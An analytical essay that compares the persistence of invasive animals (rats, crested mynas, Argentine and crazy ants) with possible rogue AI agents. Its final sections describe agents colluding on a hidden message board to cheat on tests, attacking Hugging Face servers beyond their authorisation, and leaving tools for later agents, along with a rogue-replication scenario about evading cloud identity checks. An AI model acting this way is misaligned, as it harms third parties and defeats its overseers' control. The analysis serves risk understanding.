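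People tended to introduce species with larger, more frequent litters and longer breeding lives. Even among the 149 introduced species with clear outcomes, those with larger litters were more likely to establish. Each extra offspring per litter raised the probability of establishment by 3.8 percent in relative terms, with a 0.9 percent chance that the true effect was negative. If the effect compounds, a species with litters of six would be about 16 percent more likely to establish than one with litters of two. A longer breeding life also seemed to help, but the evidence was weaker.

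Among 74 established species, each extra offspring per litter also raised the probability of spreading widely by 4.9 percent. Each extra litter a year raised it by 3.8 percent, though this result was less certain.

In 2012 Daniel Sol, Miquel Vall-llosera and colleagues reached a different conclusion about birds. Their submitted manuscript, included in Vall-llosera's doctoral thesis *Avian invasions*, covers 2,760 introductions of 428 species. Of these introductions, 1,292 succeeded, meaning that the population lasted at least 20 years without declining.

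The team estimated each species' maximum growth rate from its fecundity, lifespan and age at first breeding, and found no clear link between that rate and success. Birds that laid larger clutches did slightly worse. Each extra egg lowered the odds of establishing by about 10 percent (a change in log odds of -0.11, standard error 0.035), but this result became uncertain once the team accounted for brain size and the number of birds released.

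The strongest life-history predictor of establishment was how many times a bird could expect to breed in its life. A bird that raises one brood a year for two years has two attempts, while one that raises two broods a year for ten years has 20. In the team's best model, which used 635 introductions, a tenfold difference multiplied the odds of establishing by about eight, though the data are consistent with anything from about two to 36.

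Vall-llosera and colleagues suggest that a bird with many chances to breed loses little if one attempt fails, and can skip a bad season. It also has time to learn where to find food and which predators to avoid. *Brain Size and Life History Interact to Predict Urban Tolerance in Birds* notes that such species are also more likely to establish themselves in cities.

Birds can spread their reproduction over many breeding attempts by living long, raising several broods a year, or both, so spreading it out doesn't require breeding slowly. The species with the most attempts combined several broods a year with a fairly long life. More broods a year would also tend to raise a population's growth rate, so the bird results aren't evidence against frequent breeding itself.

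These findings are also consistent with the idea that fast growth helps very small populations. In the team's simulations of populations over 100 years, faster growth reduced the risk of extinction, but mainly when very few birds founded the population. Growth rate also seemed to matter more in the real introductions when people released fewer birds, although the effect was never statistically clear.

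*Fast life history traits promote invasion success in amphibians and reptiles* (Allen, Street and Capellini, 2017) found that amphibians with larger clutches and reptiles with more frequent clutches established more often. In this respect, both groups resemble mammals more than birds. Each extra egg raised an amphibian's probability of establishing by 2.3 percent, and each extra clutch a year raised a reptile's by 2.8 percent.

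Allen and colleagues suggest several reasons why birds might differ:

- Birds live unusually long for their size. One model suggests that high fecundity raises the risk of extinction for long-lived animals but not for short-lived ones.
- Their long lives and relatively large brains may make it easier for them to explore and learn.
- Young amphibians, reptiles and small mammals die at much higher rates than adults, so producing many young quickly may matter more after a bad year.
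- People usually release adult animals. Adults of a fast-breeding species can produce many young at once, which gives short-lived animals a larger head start.

Differences in method could explain part of the disagreement. The bird study analysed each introduction, whereas the mammal study counted a species as successful if it had succeeded anywhere. Capellini and colleagues tested whether spreading out reproduction helped mammals and found no sign that it did, but their estimate was too imprecise to firmly rule out an effect as large as the one in birds.

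Together, the two studies suggest that producing many offspring helps many animals become established, but that for some, spreading reproduction over many breeding attempts works at least as well. Neither study measured persistence over centuries.

### Removing every animal

Eradication is the hardest test of whether fast breeding makes a population permanent. In 1995 the researchers Mary Bomford and Peter O'Brien wrote that eradication requires people to be able to reach every animal that could breed, remove animals faster than they reproduce at every population size, and prevent others from arriving.

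Islands often meet these conditions. A 2007 review led by the conservation biologist Gregg Howald counted 332 successful eradications of rodents from islands and 35 failures, a success rate of about 90 percent. Nearly all of them used poison. This rate probably overstates how easy eradication is, since conservationists choose islands where they expect to succeed and may not report every failure. Still, people have completely removed rats and mice, which are among the fastest-breeding mammals, from islands hundreds of times.

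The largest successful rat eradication was on South Georgia, a mountainous island in the South Atlantic that brown rats reached on sealing and whaling ships. Between 2011 and 2015, the South Georgia Heritage Trust used helicopters to spread poison bait over more than 1,000 square kilometres. Glaciers divided the rats into separate populations, so the team could clear one area without rats moving in from the next. Surveyors with trained dogs later found no rodents, and the trust declared the island rodent-free in 2018.

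Rapid breeding offers little protection against a campaign like this. If the bait takes three weeks to kill every rat in an area, a population that grows at 0.2 a month could increase by at most about 15 percent in that time. The newborn rats would soon die too, either from eating the bait or from starvation after their mothers died.

A few survivors can save a rat population from eradication. If an area has 10,000 rats and each has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping the poison, the chance of killing them all is only about 37 percent. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping, the chance of killing them all rises to about 90 percent. On Gough Island, conservationists spread bait by helicopter in 2021 to try to remove the mice that eat seabird chicks, but a surviving mouse turned up that December. A high growth rate makes such a failure serious, because the survivors can refill the island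 within a few years.

Slower methods, such as trapping, have to outpace breeding for much longer. In the logistic model, if people remove animals at a constant rate h per head, the population settles at K(1 − h/r), and it dies out only if h is greater than r. Suppose a rat population is at its K of 1,000 and has an r of 0.2 a month. Removing rats at a rate of 0.1 a month would leave 500. At 0.3 a month, the population would fall to one rat, but only after nearly five years. The trappers would have to keep up that rate throughout, even though the last few rats are usually the hardest to find.

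The poisoning in Salvador failed these conditions, because it missed many houses and nothing stopped rats from moving in from surrounding streets.

The Canadian province of Alberta has kept brown rats from becoming established, although it is not an island. Rats reached its eastern border from Saskatchewan in 1950. The province set up a control zone along the border, about 600 kilometres long and 30 wide, where inspectors check farms and destroy any rats they find. They dealt with more than 500 infestations in 1955, but the number fell sharply after 1959, and in some recent years they have found none in the zone.

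Geography helps a great deal. Mountains, northern forest and thinly populated prairie limit the routes by which rats can arrive, and cold winters make them depend largely on buildings, so inspectors know where to look. Inspectors also usually find rats early, when there are few to remove. If two rats multiplied at a rate of 0.2 a month, there would be about seven after six months and 22 after a year.

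Alberta cannot prevent rats from returning, because trucks and trains still bring them in. In 2012 officials had to remove a colony from a landfill in Medicine Hat. The province remains essentially free of rats only because its inspectors have kept removing new arrivals for more than 70 years. If they stopped, rats breed so quickly that a few arrivals could become an established population within a few years.

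## Invaders with the same traits that collapsed

House mice, rats and house sparrows can all eat many foods, live close to people and breed quickly. Quite a few invaders with the same three traits have collapsed or died out, so having all three does not make an invader permanent.

### Introduced birds in four places

Aagaard and Lockwood used records from the Christmas Bird Count, in which observers note every bird they see or hear in one day within a fixed circle 15 miles across. Of 68 introduced populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami, 44 declined at some point and 16 collapsed. The collapses took just under four years on average.

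The collapse rate is between 24 percent (16 of 68) and 36 percent (16 of 44), depending on how many of the 24 populations that Aagaard and Lockwood excluded are counted. Some of them never declined and should be counted. Others should stay excluded because people hunted or controlled them or because their records are shorter than ten years.

Neither the birds' taxonomic order nor the region explained much of the difference in how far and how fast populations fell. This was a weak test, because the data covered only three orders and four places, and most of the parrots were in Miami.

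Seven species had populations in more than one place. Three collapsed nowhere, two collapsed everywhere, and two collapsed in one place but not the other. This is weak evidence that the species matters, because if every population had the same 40 percent chance of collapsing, five or more of the seven species would have the same outcome everywhere about a fifth of the time.

The house sparrow was counted as one of the three species that never collapsed only because of how the study defined a collapse. Its three populations each fell by more than 90 percent. In Los Angeles the sparrows fell by 97 percent in about four years, but stayed that low for only two. In Miami they stayed down for one year, and in Hawaii the fall took 17 years. The common myna, an Asian starling that thrives around towns and farms, did meet the definition of a collapse in Hawaii.

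Some of these falls are probably exaggerated. Aagaard and Lockwood allowed for counting errors in their model, but they still measured each fall from a maximum, a method that gave Strayer and colleagues false busts. The common myna's peak of 135 birds per hour of searching was the highest in the dataset, and one year's count near a large roost could produce a peak like that.

Of the 16 populations that did collapse, four later climbed back above the threshold. Six stayed at or below it until their records ended, and six recovered somewhat before falling again or dying out. By the same method, three of 12 declining native bird populations in Hawaii also collapsed, compared with ten of 28 introduced ones.

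### The crested myna of Vancouver

The crested myna, a black starling from China and Southeast Asia, lived in Vancouver for about a century. Residents saw two pairs there in 1897, and the population may have started with as few as four birds. By 1920, about 1,200 mynas gathered at the main winter roost. One estimate for 1925 was 6,000 to 7,000 birds, and another from around 1927 was 20,000. Growing from four birds to either estimate takes a growth rate of nearly 0.3 a year, or a doubling about every two and a half years.

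*The Crested Myna, or Chinese Starling, in the Pacific Northwest* (Scheffer and Cottam, 1935) reports a study for the US government, which feared that the birds would spread south. The stomachs of 117 adults held fruit, insects, leaves, grain and rubbish. Rubbish was 43 percent of the food in May but almost absent in August, when fruit was ripe. The birds nested under eaves, in drainpipes and in old woodpecker holes, and rarely lived far from people.

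In 1924 a writer named Wood had predicted from much the same facts that the myna would "breed in hundreds of thousands and literally occupy the land". Wood thought food, climate, nest sites and a lack of enemies all favoured it. Seven years later, Scheffer counted no more than 500 birds at the winter roost and concluded that the population was shrinking or at best holding steady.

*Population Trends of Introduced Birds in Western North America* (Johnston and Garrett, 1994) gives an estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 crested mynas for 1960. Winter counts in Vancouver averaged 755 birds a year between 1967 and 1971, 142 a decade later and 18 between 1987 and 1991. The last two birds died in February 2003, according to Animal People's *R.I.P. Vancouver crested mynas* (2003).

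Researchers have proposed several causes:

- People cut up the burnt tree stumps where many mynas nested and used them for fuel, and the city spread over the land where the stumps had stood.
- Cars replaced horses, whose droppings had contained undigested grain.
- The birds were poorly suited to the climate. Stanford University's *Avian Invaders* attributes their failure to spread to incubation habits better suited to the tropics. Scheffer and Cottam followed one pair that took 66 days from choosing a nest site to raising independent young, so they doubted that mynas in Vancouver usually had time for a second brood. In warmer places the species raises two or three a year.
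- European starlings arrived in the middle of the 20th century. They also nest in holes and eat a wide range of foods.

The share of the decline we can attribute to starlings depends on the early estimates. If there were 20,000 mynas in 1927, most of the loss could have happened before any starlings arrived. But the Beaty Museum in Vancouver dates the start of the decline to the 1950s, when it says starlings reached the city, and cites an estimate of 5,000 to 6,000 mynas in the early 1970s. If that is right and the figure of 20,000 was too high, the population may have changed little for decades before it crashed. Scheffer's low roost count supports an earlier decline, but it covers only one roost in one winter.

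By the strict definition, the mynas may never have collapsed, because the five-year averages of their winter counts never fell by 90 percent within ten years. Spotted doves in Los Angeles also declined slowly, by more than 99.9 percent over 35 years. A definition that requires a rapid fall is useful for finding crashes, but it misses populations that dwindle slowly.

The starling's history also counts against predicting persistence from traits. Birds Connect Seattle reports that a club released 35 pairs of starlings in Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892. The birds established themselves but disappeared in 1901 or 1902. Starlings released in New York in 1890 spread across the continent and reached the west coast by 1942. The species, and presumably its traits, were the same in both cities.

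### Argentine ants in New Zealand

Argentine ants became established in Auckland in 1990 and travelled between towns in freight, pot plants and vehicles. They eat many foods, and they can reach enormous numbers because ants from different nests cooperate as one "supercolony" instead of fighting.

Cooling, Hartley and colleagues (2012), in *The widespread collapse of an invasive species*, searched sites in New Zealand where the ants had previously been recorded. The ants had disappeared from 40 percent of them. The researchers estimated that populations lasted 14.1 years on average (95 percent confidence interval 12.9 to 15.3 years). *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* adds that the survey covered 150 sites, and that many of the remaining populations had shrunk from numerous nests over several hectares to one or two nests.

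Landcare Research's *Invasive ants not dying out, just moving on* (2011) disputed the result. Darren Ward, a scientist there, pointed out that Argentine ants often move their nests, that householders and pest controllers had treated some sites, and that searchers had only a 50 to 60 percent chance of finding the ants where they were present.

The last objection is serious. If the ants were still at all 150 sites and searchers had a 55 percent chance of finding them, a single search of each site would miss them at about 68, more than the 60 or so where they seemed to have vanished. Two independent searches of each site would miss them at about 30, and three at about 14. Poor detection is less convincing as an explanation for the shrinkage seen at sites where searchers did find ants, so many populations probably did decline, though perhaps fewer than 40 percent disappeared.

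Nobody has established why the populations collapsed. *Populations of invasive ants die out naturally* (2011), a release from Victoria University of Wellington, reports that New Zealand's Argentine ants probably came from a single nest, and that their lack of genetic variety may have left them vulnerable to disease. They may instead have eaten most of their prey. Elsewhere, Argentine ants eat less animal food the longer they occupy a site, which suggests that they use it up. Climate also seems to matter, because populations lasted longer at warmer sites.

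### Tawny crazy ants in Texas

Tawny crazy ants provide the best evidence of why an invader collapsed, because researchers reproduced the collapse. These South American ants broke out in Texas in 2002. They are omnivores, and they can become so dense that columns several centimetres wide climb most tree trunks.

*Pathogen-mediated natural and manipulated population collapse in an invasive social insect* (LeBrun, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports on 15 local populations followed for up to nine years. Thirteen of them carried or caught a microsporidian, a single-celled parasite related to fungi. All 13 declined, and about eight disappeared. In a typical year, an infected population shrank by 86 percent, while uninfected ones varied a lot but showed no overall decline.

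This pattern alone could not show that the parasite was responsible, since populations already in decline might have been more likely to catch it. So LeBrun and colleagues released infected ants into two other populations. The parasite reached its maximum spread at both sites in about 200 days, and the ants were gone from the study areas within 2 to 2.6 years.

At one of the two sites, later tests showed that some ants were already lightly infected before the release. The other site is better evidence, because the team had checked it 28 times over three years without finding the parasite. The experiment covered only two sites, but none of the uninfected populations the team watched over a similar period became scarce.

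The parasite seems to destroy colonies by shortening workers' lives. Colonies produce almost no young between September and April, so the autumn's workers must survive until spring to raise the next generation. In the laboratory, groups of infected ants collected in autumn or winter typically lost three quarters of their workers in 68 days, compared with 207 days for uninfected groups. Infected queens would therefore reach spring with too few workers to raise their young.

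Parasites don't usually wipe out their hosts, because they spread less easily as hosts become scarce. Here the parasite infected nearly every nest before ant numbers had fallen much. Crazy ants from different nests move freely between them and share food, which helps them dominate new places but also spreads disease.

The ants have some defences against the parasite. The University of Texas at Austin's *Destroying Crazy Ant Nest Structure Makes Them Vulnerable to Pathogens* reports that the researchers' attempts to introduce it in the field often failed. In nests with many chambers, infected ants stayed near the edge, away from the young. The team now tears a nest apart before adding infected ants, so that all the ants have to move to a new nest together.

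Local populations of both kinds of ants vanished, but the species remained in the region. People still carry crazy ants to new places, where the ants may thrive for years before the parasite arrives.

### Comparing the traits

The scores below are rough judgements based on how each animal lived in the places described.

| Invader | Broad diet | Association with people | Fast breeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
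| House mouse | Yes | Strong in most places | Yes | Has lasted for millennia, but died out on St Kilda |
| Black rat | Yes | Strong in cold climates, weaker elsewhere | Yes | Has lasted for millennia, but largely vanished from northern Europe twice |
| Brown rat | Yes | Strong in towns | Yes | Has lasted about 300 years in Europe |
| House sparrow | Yes | Strong | Yes | Widespread, but declining in many places |
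| Crested myna | Yes | Strong | Moderate in Vancouver, faster in warmer places | Died out in Vancouver after about 106 years |
| Argentine ant | Yes | Strong | Yes | Seemingly gone from 40 percent of surveyed sites in New Zealand |
| Tawny crazy ant | Yes | Partial: people carry it, but it thrives in woods and grassland | Yes | Gone from about eight of 13 infected sites in Texas |

All seven invaders have a broad diet, so diet doesn't distinguish those that lasted from those that disappeared. Association with people is hardly a better predictor. The myna's slower breeding may have contributed to its decline, but crazy ants multiply very quickly and disappeared much sooner.

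The table shows that having all three traits is not enough to make a population permanent. We can't tell from it how much the traits improve an invader's chances, because these seven animals are not a random sample.

### How survivors can mislead

To tell whether these traits helped invaders last, we also have to know how common they are among invaders that collapsed. Nearly all the invaders that lasted have these traits, so studying only those invaders could make the traits seem to explain their success. This mistake is called survivor bias.

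Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 200 established invaders, 100 persist and 100 collapse. A broad diet occurs in 90 of those that persist and 80 of those that collapse. An invader with a broad diet then has a 90 in 170 chance of persisting, or about 53 percent, which is only three percentage points higher than the 50 percent chance for all invaders.

Three independent traits with the same percentages would raise the estimate to about 59 percent. If only 30 percent of the collapsing invaders had a broad diet, that trait alone would raise the estimate to 75 percent.

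In the first example, lacking a broad diet is more informative than having one. Ten persisting invaders and 20 collapsing ones lack a broad diet, so an invader without one has only a one in three chance of persisting. A trait can therefore be useful for ruling out weak candidates even if it is little help in judging the rest.

Diet, association with people and fast breeding help animals travel, establish and spread, so most invaders that get far enough for anyone to study their collapse probably already have at least some of these traits. The traits could therefore matter a great deal early in an invasion but be poor predictors of which established populations will last.

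### Other explanations for persistence

**The number of separate populations** may matter more than any trait. If each population has a 50 percent chance of dying out within a century, a species with ten independent populations has only about a 0.1 percent chance of disappearing in that time. Vancouver's mynas were essentially one population, with a few outlying colonies. House sparrow counts in Salt Lake City fell by about 90 percent between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, a decline comparable to the myna's, but sparrows also lived in thousands of other towns.

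Separate populations offer less protection if the same thing can kill them all. If a disease had a 20 percent chance of destroying every population, the species would have at least a 20 percent chance of disappearing, however many populations it had. Tawny crazy ants are closer to this case, because their local populations are far apart but share a weakness.

**Low genetic variety** could plausibly explain a shared weakness. The Argentine ants probably came from one nest, and the mynas from one or two pairs. But Strayer and colleagues note that some invaders with very little genetic variety have done very well, citing a history of Japanese knotweed in Britain. The house mice of Kerguelen also seem to descend mostly from a single colonization, and they are still there.

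**Repeated introduction** can rescue a struggling population or replace one that has died out. Johnston and Garrett report that about half of the 84 bird species introduced to western North America still live there. The successful species tended to have been introduced several times, have large native ranges, produce many young and be able to use what people provide. They add that no single trait guarantees success.

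Repeated releases can also make a population look more durable than it is. People have released ring-necked pheasants in western North America for over a century. Some populations sustain themselves despite hunting every autumn, but others need occasional new birds, and those in rapidly urbanizing areas such as southern California have almost disappeared. Someone who knew only where pheasants were present couldn't tell which populations would survive without new releases.

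**Conditions at the site** may be the most important factor. David Redding and colleagues concluded in 2019, from thousands of bird introductions around the world, that conditions at the release site were the main influence on whether the birds established. Birds were more likely to establish where the climate resembled that of their native range and where other alien species were present. The study measured establishment rather than persistence, but the crested myna's slow breeding in Vancouver and the Argentine ant's longer survival at warm sites suggest that site conditions affect persistence too.

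Site conditions and the number of populations explain these cases better than the three traits do. They can explain why starlings failed in Portland but spread from New York, or why mynas dwindled in a city where starlings later thrived. But it is easy to find something unfavourable about a site after a population has died out. A fair test would measure the sites before anyone knew the outcome.

### Data that could settle the question

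For such a test, researchers would first list established populations without knowing which ones later collapsed. The list would include several populations of each species in different places, to separate the effects of species and site. Researchers would score each species' diet, dependence on people and breeding rate in its native range, so that success abroad could not influence the scores. They would also record every known release, the founders' genetic variety, the climate, the other species present and any attempts at control.

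Observers would then have to count each population in the same way every year for many decades, and estimate how often they missed animals that were there. For a population still alive at the end, the analysis would need to treat the length of the record as a minimum lifespan. It should also use a measure of decline that doesn't depend on a single high count. In Strayer and colleagues' simulations, a method for detecting lasting shifts in the average gave few false alarms.

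Detecting the difference between 90 and 80 percent in the invented example would take a list of about 200 persisting and 200 collapsing populations, with the usual 80 percent chance of finding a real effect and 5 percent chance of a false alarm. It would take more if many of the populations belonged to the same species, because they would not be fully independent. Aagaard and Lockwood had 44 populations, only 16 of which had collapsed.

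## What rogue AI agents would live on

Local conditions explained what happened to mynas and starlings better than the birds' traits did. For rogue AI agents, the most important local conditions are who supplies their computing power and whether that supplier would notice them and cut them off.

### What a running agent needs

An AI agent is a program that sends text to a model, acts on the reply, for example by running a command or sending a message, and then repeats the cycle. The program itself can run on almost any computer, but the model is large and expensive to run. To keep going, an agent needs:

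- a model, either as a copy of the weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) or through access to one that somebody else runs
- processors with enough memory to hold the weights
- electricity
- a network connection, to reach anything outside its own machine
- usually money, to pay for the rest

The best models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the strongest model whose weights anyone can download. It has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, over 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes, so a hijacked laptop could run only a much smaller and weaker model.

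An agent that uses someone else's copy of a model doesn't need its own hardware, but it has to pay for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. At those prices, an agent that read 10 million tokens a day and wrote one million would pay $30 a day.

### How rogue replication would work

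Rogue replication is a possible future in which AI agents copy themselves, get their own computing power and survive attempts to shut them down. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes one version of this future as a fictional scenario. It branches off from *AI 2027*, a better-known scenario by the AI Futures Project.

The scenario begins when a developer publishes the weights of a capable enough model. Some people run the model carelessly. Others deliberately send it out with some cryptocurrency to get started and instructions to copy itself.

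The agents then earn money, legally or illegally, and multiply by spending most of it on more computing. Many also send some back to the people who launched them.

Governments and AI companies respond by hunting down the most harmful agents first. They can't remove all of them without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. They require cloud companies to check who their customers are, but many agents get around the checks with stolen identities or human helpers.

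The release of rogue agents is the easiest part to believe, because it takes only one careless or malicious person with enough hardware. Growth is harder to believe, because the agents would have to earn more than they cost. Whether they could survive a crackdown depends heavily on where they run.

### Three places an agent could run

| Where the model runs | Who supplies the computing | Who notices a loss | Who can cut it off |
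|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company's paid service | The AI company | The account holder, if someone has stolen the account | The AI company, for all its customers at once |
| Rented machines | A cloud company | Nobody, as long as the agent pays its bills | The cloud company |
| Machines used without permission | An owner who doesn't know about it | The owner, through high bills, slow machines or security alerts | Each owner separately |

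**A paid service** gives the supplier the most control, because the AI company runs the model, counts every token and decides how fast each customer may use it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credit in six days while analysing a large set of records with OpenAI's models. It could work quickly only because OpenAI raised its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A rogue agent on such a service would depend on one company, much as corncockle depended on farmers to sow its seeds.

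**Rented machines** are harder to police because the supplier profits from the agent. In Ånestrand's scenario, a cloud company notices several accounts paying in cryptocurrency for very large workloads and suspects that a capable AI is behind them. If the company reported it, the authorities would probably confiscate the model without compensation, so the company, or one of its employees, copies the weights and sells access to them.

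An agent that pays its rent is also closer to a domesticated animal, in Kohl's sense, than to a commensal, because the income it provides gives some people a reason to keep it.

**Machines used without permission** are the closest equivalent of a barn full of spilled grain. In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported an AI agent that hijacks other people's AI models to carry out cyber-attacks. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes it as designed to run a full attack without human intervention.

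*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agent served a scheme to mine cryptocurrency. *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* ("One order, 100,000 actions"; Antipov, 2026) adds that the victims will pay the bill. Since a person apparently gave the order, this agent is closer to a criminal's tool than to a rogue agent. But it shows that some owners leave AI models exposed, and that an agent can find and use them.

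### Numbers follow supply

In the model of rats living on kitchen waste, the equilibrium number of rats is N* = eS/d − m/a. The same formula can describe agents living on machines that their owners have left unprotected. The supply, S, is then the number of machines newly exposed each day. The number of agents rises with the supply and with how many agents each captured machine can run (e). It falls if owners shut down captured machines faster (d), secure more of the exposed machines before any agent finds them (m), or make exposed machines harder to find (which lowers a).

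Suppose 100 machines become exposed each day and each can run one agent. Each day, owners shut down 5 percent of the agents and secure 10 percent of the machines still exposed. Each agent finds 0.1 percent of the exposed machines a day. The population settles at 1,900 agents.

Like poisoning rats, purging 90 percent of the agents once would have no lasting effect. Halving the supply would reduce the population to 900 for as long as the supply stayed low. Detecting agents twice as fast would have the same effect, but only while owners kept it up.

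If an agent's model were so large that it needed 20 of these machines working together, e would fall to 0.05 and the population would die out. An agent could avoid this by running a smaller model, but it would then probably be worse at finding machines.

The formula works less well for agents that earn their own money, because their supply of money grows with their numbers. If an agent costs $30 a day to run and earns $33, ten agents can pay for an eleventh. If it earns $27, ten agents can support only nine, and the population shrinks unless someone subsidises it.

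Agents that paid their own way would still be limited in number, because they would compete for the same customers and fraud victims. Their total income would depend on what people were willing to pay for and what they failed to protect. If all the work and fraud open to the agents were worth $300,000 a day, and each agent cost $30 a day to run, that income could support 10,000 of them.

### Open weights remove one point of control

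When a company keeps a model's weights to itself, it can stop every agent that uses the model, unless someone has stolen a copy. It loses that power when it publishes the weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and released the weights on November 4. During the 12 days in between, it could have cut off any customer. Since the release, anyone with a copy and enough hardware has been able to run the model without Moonshot's permission.

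Publishing a model's weights leaves the other controls in place. Somebody still owns the processors, pays for the electricity and provides the network connection. Withdrawing any of these stops the agents that rely on it.

Stored weights can also outlast every agent that runs on them. A file on a disk needs no processor time, and someone can start the model again years later. Open weights resemble buried poppy seeds in this respect. Shutting down every running copy might therefore end an outbreak without preventing another.

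The best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones. For *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka took each open model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

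These figures suggest that if a closed model became good enough to sustain itself without people, a model of similar general ability would be available to download within about three to six months. This estimate is rough because neither index measures how well a model can find computing power or avoid detection. As Raschka points out, AI companies also have private models that may have reached the same scores earlier.

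### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The best-documented case of AI agents getting out of control began in OpenAI's research environment. In July 2026 the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used it mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test.

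About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mostly for clues about how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The models ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI supplied their weights, processors and electricity throughout. The agents also ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and on a machine that a third party had rented from the cloud company Modal, but they used these machines as tools and places to work from.

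These agents don't fully meet this report's definition of a rogue AI agent, because OpenAI had authorised them to run, though not to do what they did.

The attack faded when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, including the 11 most important coordinators METR identified. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

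Some of what the agents had made outlasted them, and later agents could use it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to it.

The message board came back after OpenAI erased it. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May. On July 6, after a security investigation, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the messages. It restarted its tests on July 7, and by the next day new agents were leaving messages. The company had trained the main model while earlier boards were in use, so the model may have learned to leave messages during training.

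This resembles the return of black rats to northern Europe after people rebuilt the towns and the grain trade. OpenAI had removed the messages, but it then supplied more impossible tasks, another shared store and new agents, which filled the same role as the earlier ones.

OpenAI didn't notice the problem quickly, even though it owned the computers. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents misusing the package store, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI took until July 20 to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. It was already paying for the computing they used, so their bills would not have looked like theft, and metering their usage would not have shown what they were doing.

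OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. In the first hours of July 20, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the package store that the agents had used for messages. By July 23, the company had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of models. Even though it controlled all the hardware, it took almost another week, until July 29, to find and shut down the last copy, another version of the model that was still in light use.

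### Messages on neglected websites

More cases came to light in September. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes what independent researchers found when they searched the web for traces of agents that OpenAI seemed to have built. The researchers think these agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because the newly found agents had permission to use the web.

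Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, agents exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Other agents collected public crime figures from an FBI website, using access keys that people had left exposed online.

The agents used these sites as noticeboards and sources of data, and there is no sign that the sites supplied the computing power to run a model. The reports don't establish whose computers the agents were running on, or when their runs ended. Edits and messages could stay online after the agent that posted them had stopped running, so activity on a website over several months doesn't show that any one agent lasted that long.

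Still, the wiki shows how agents could live on a surplus that nobody watches. A few extra edits are almost no burden to the teacher, much as a mouse eats only a few grams of a farmer's grain a day. The public learned of the edits only through outside researchers.

### Did 100,000 rogue agents appear?

In Ånestrand's scenario, the first wave of rogue agents begins in mid-2026 and reaches about 100,000 running instances by November. Of these, 70 percent concentrate on earning money, 20 percent on cyberwarfare, 7 percent on other goals and 3 percent on causing destruction. By early 2027 there are about a million. A comment below the scenario puts the upper limit at a few million, because the model most of them run by then is so large.

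The public record to early December 2026 contains nothing close to this. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four kinds of incident. By October, AI agents had broken into other people's systems and out of their own restricted environments, but full escape and infiltration by insiders "remain hypothetical". In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still described rogue agents taking over the internet as a future danger, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

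Nobody has published a count of rogue agents. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against a large population than against a small one. At $30 a day each, 100,000 agents would use $3 million of computing a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. Victims, cloud companies or investigators would probably have noticed some of that use. A few hundred agents spread over many accounts would be much easier to miss.

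The comparison also depends on what counts as rogue. Ånestrand includes agents that nobody can control any more, even if they still follow their owners' instructions and send them money. The agent Symantec found has a similar purpose to the scenario's largest group, although its operators may still be able to stop it. The scenario may therefore have been right about one use people would find for such agents, but wrong so far about how many there would be.

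The shortfall may exist because today's open models can't keep themselves running for long, or because they earn less than they cost to run. Criminals may also prefer agents they can control, since an agent outside their control might stop sending them money. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. However, Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July, and no large wave of rogue agents has been reported since, which suggests that publishing strong models is not enough by itself to start one quickly.

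### A surplus with an owner and a meter

Rogue agents would most resemble commensals when living on things that people leave exposed and don't check. In July one agent found access keys belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a single public dataset. A key still works after an agent uses it, and people will presumably keep leaving new ones online whatever agents do, just as restaurants keep filling their bins. Each owner also loses so little at first that many have no reason to check for misuse.

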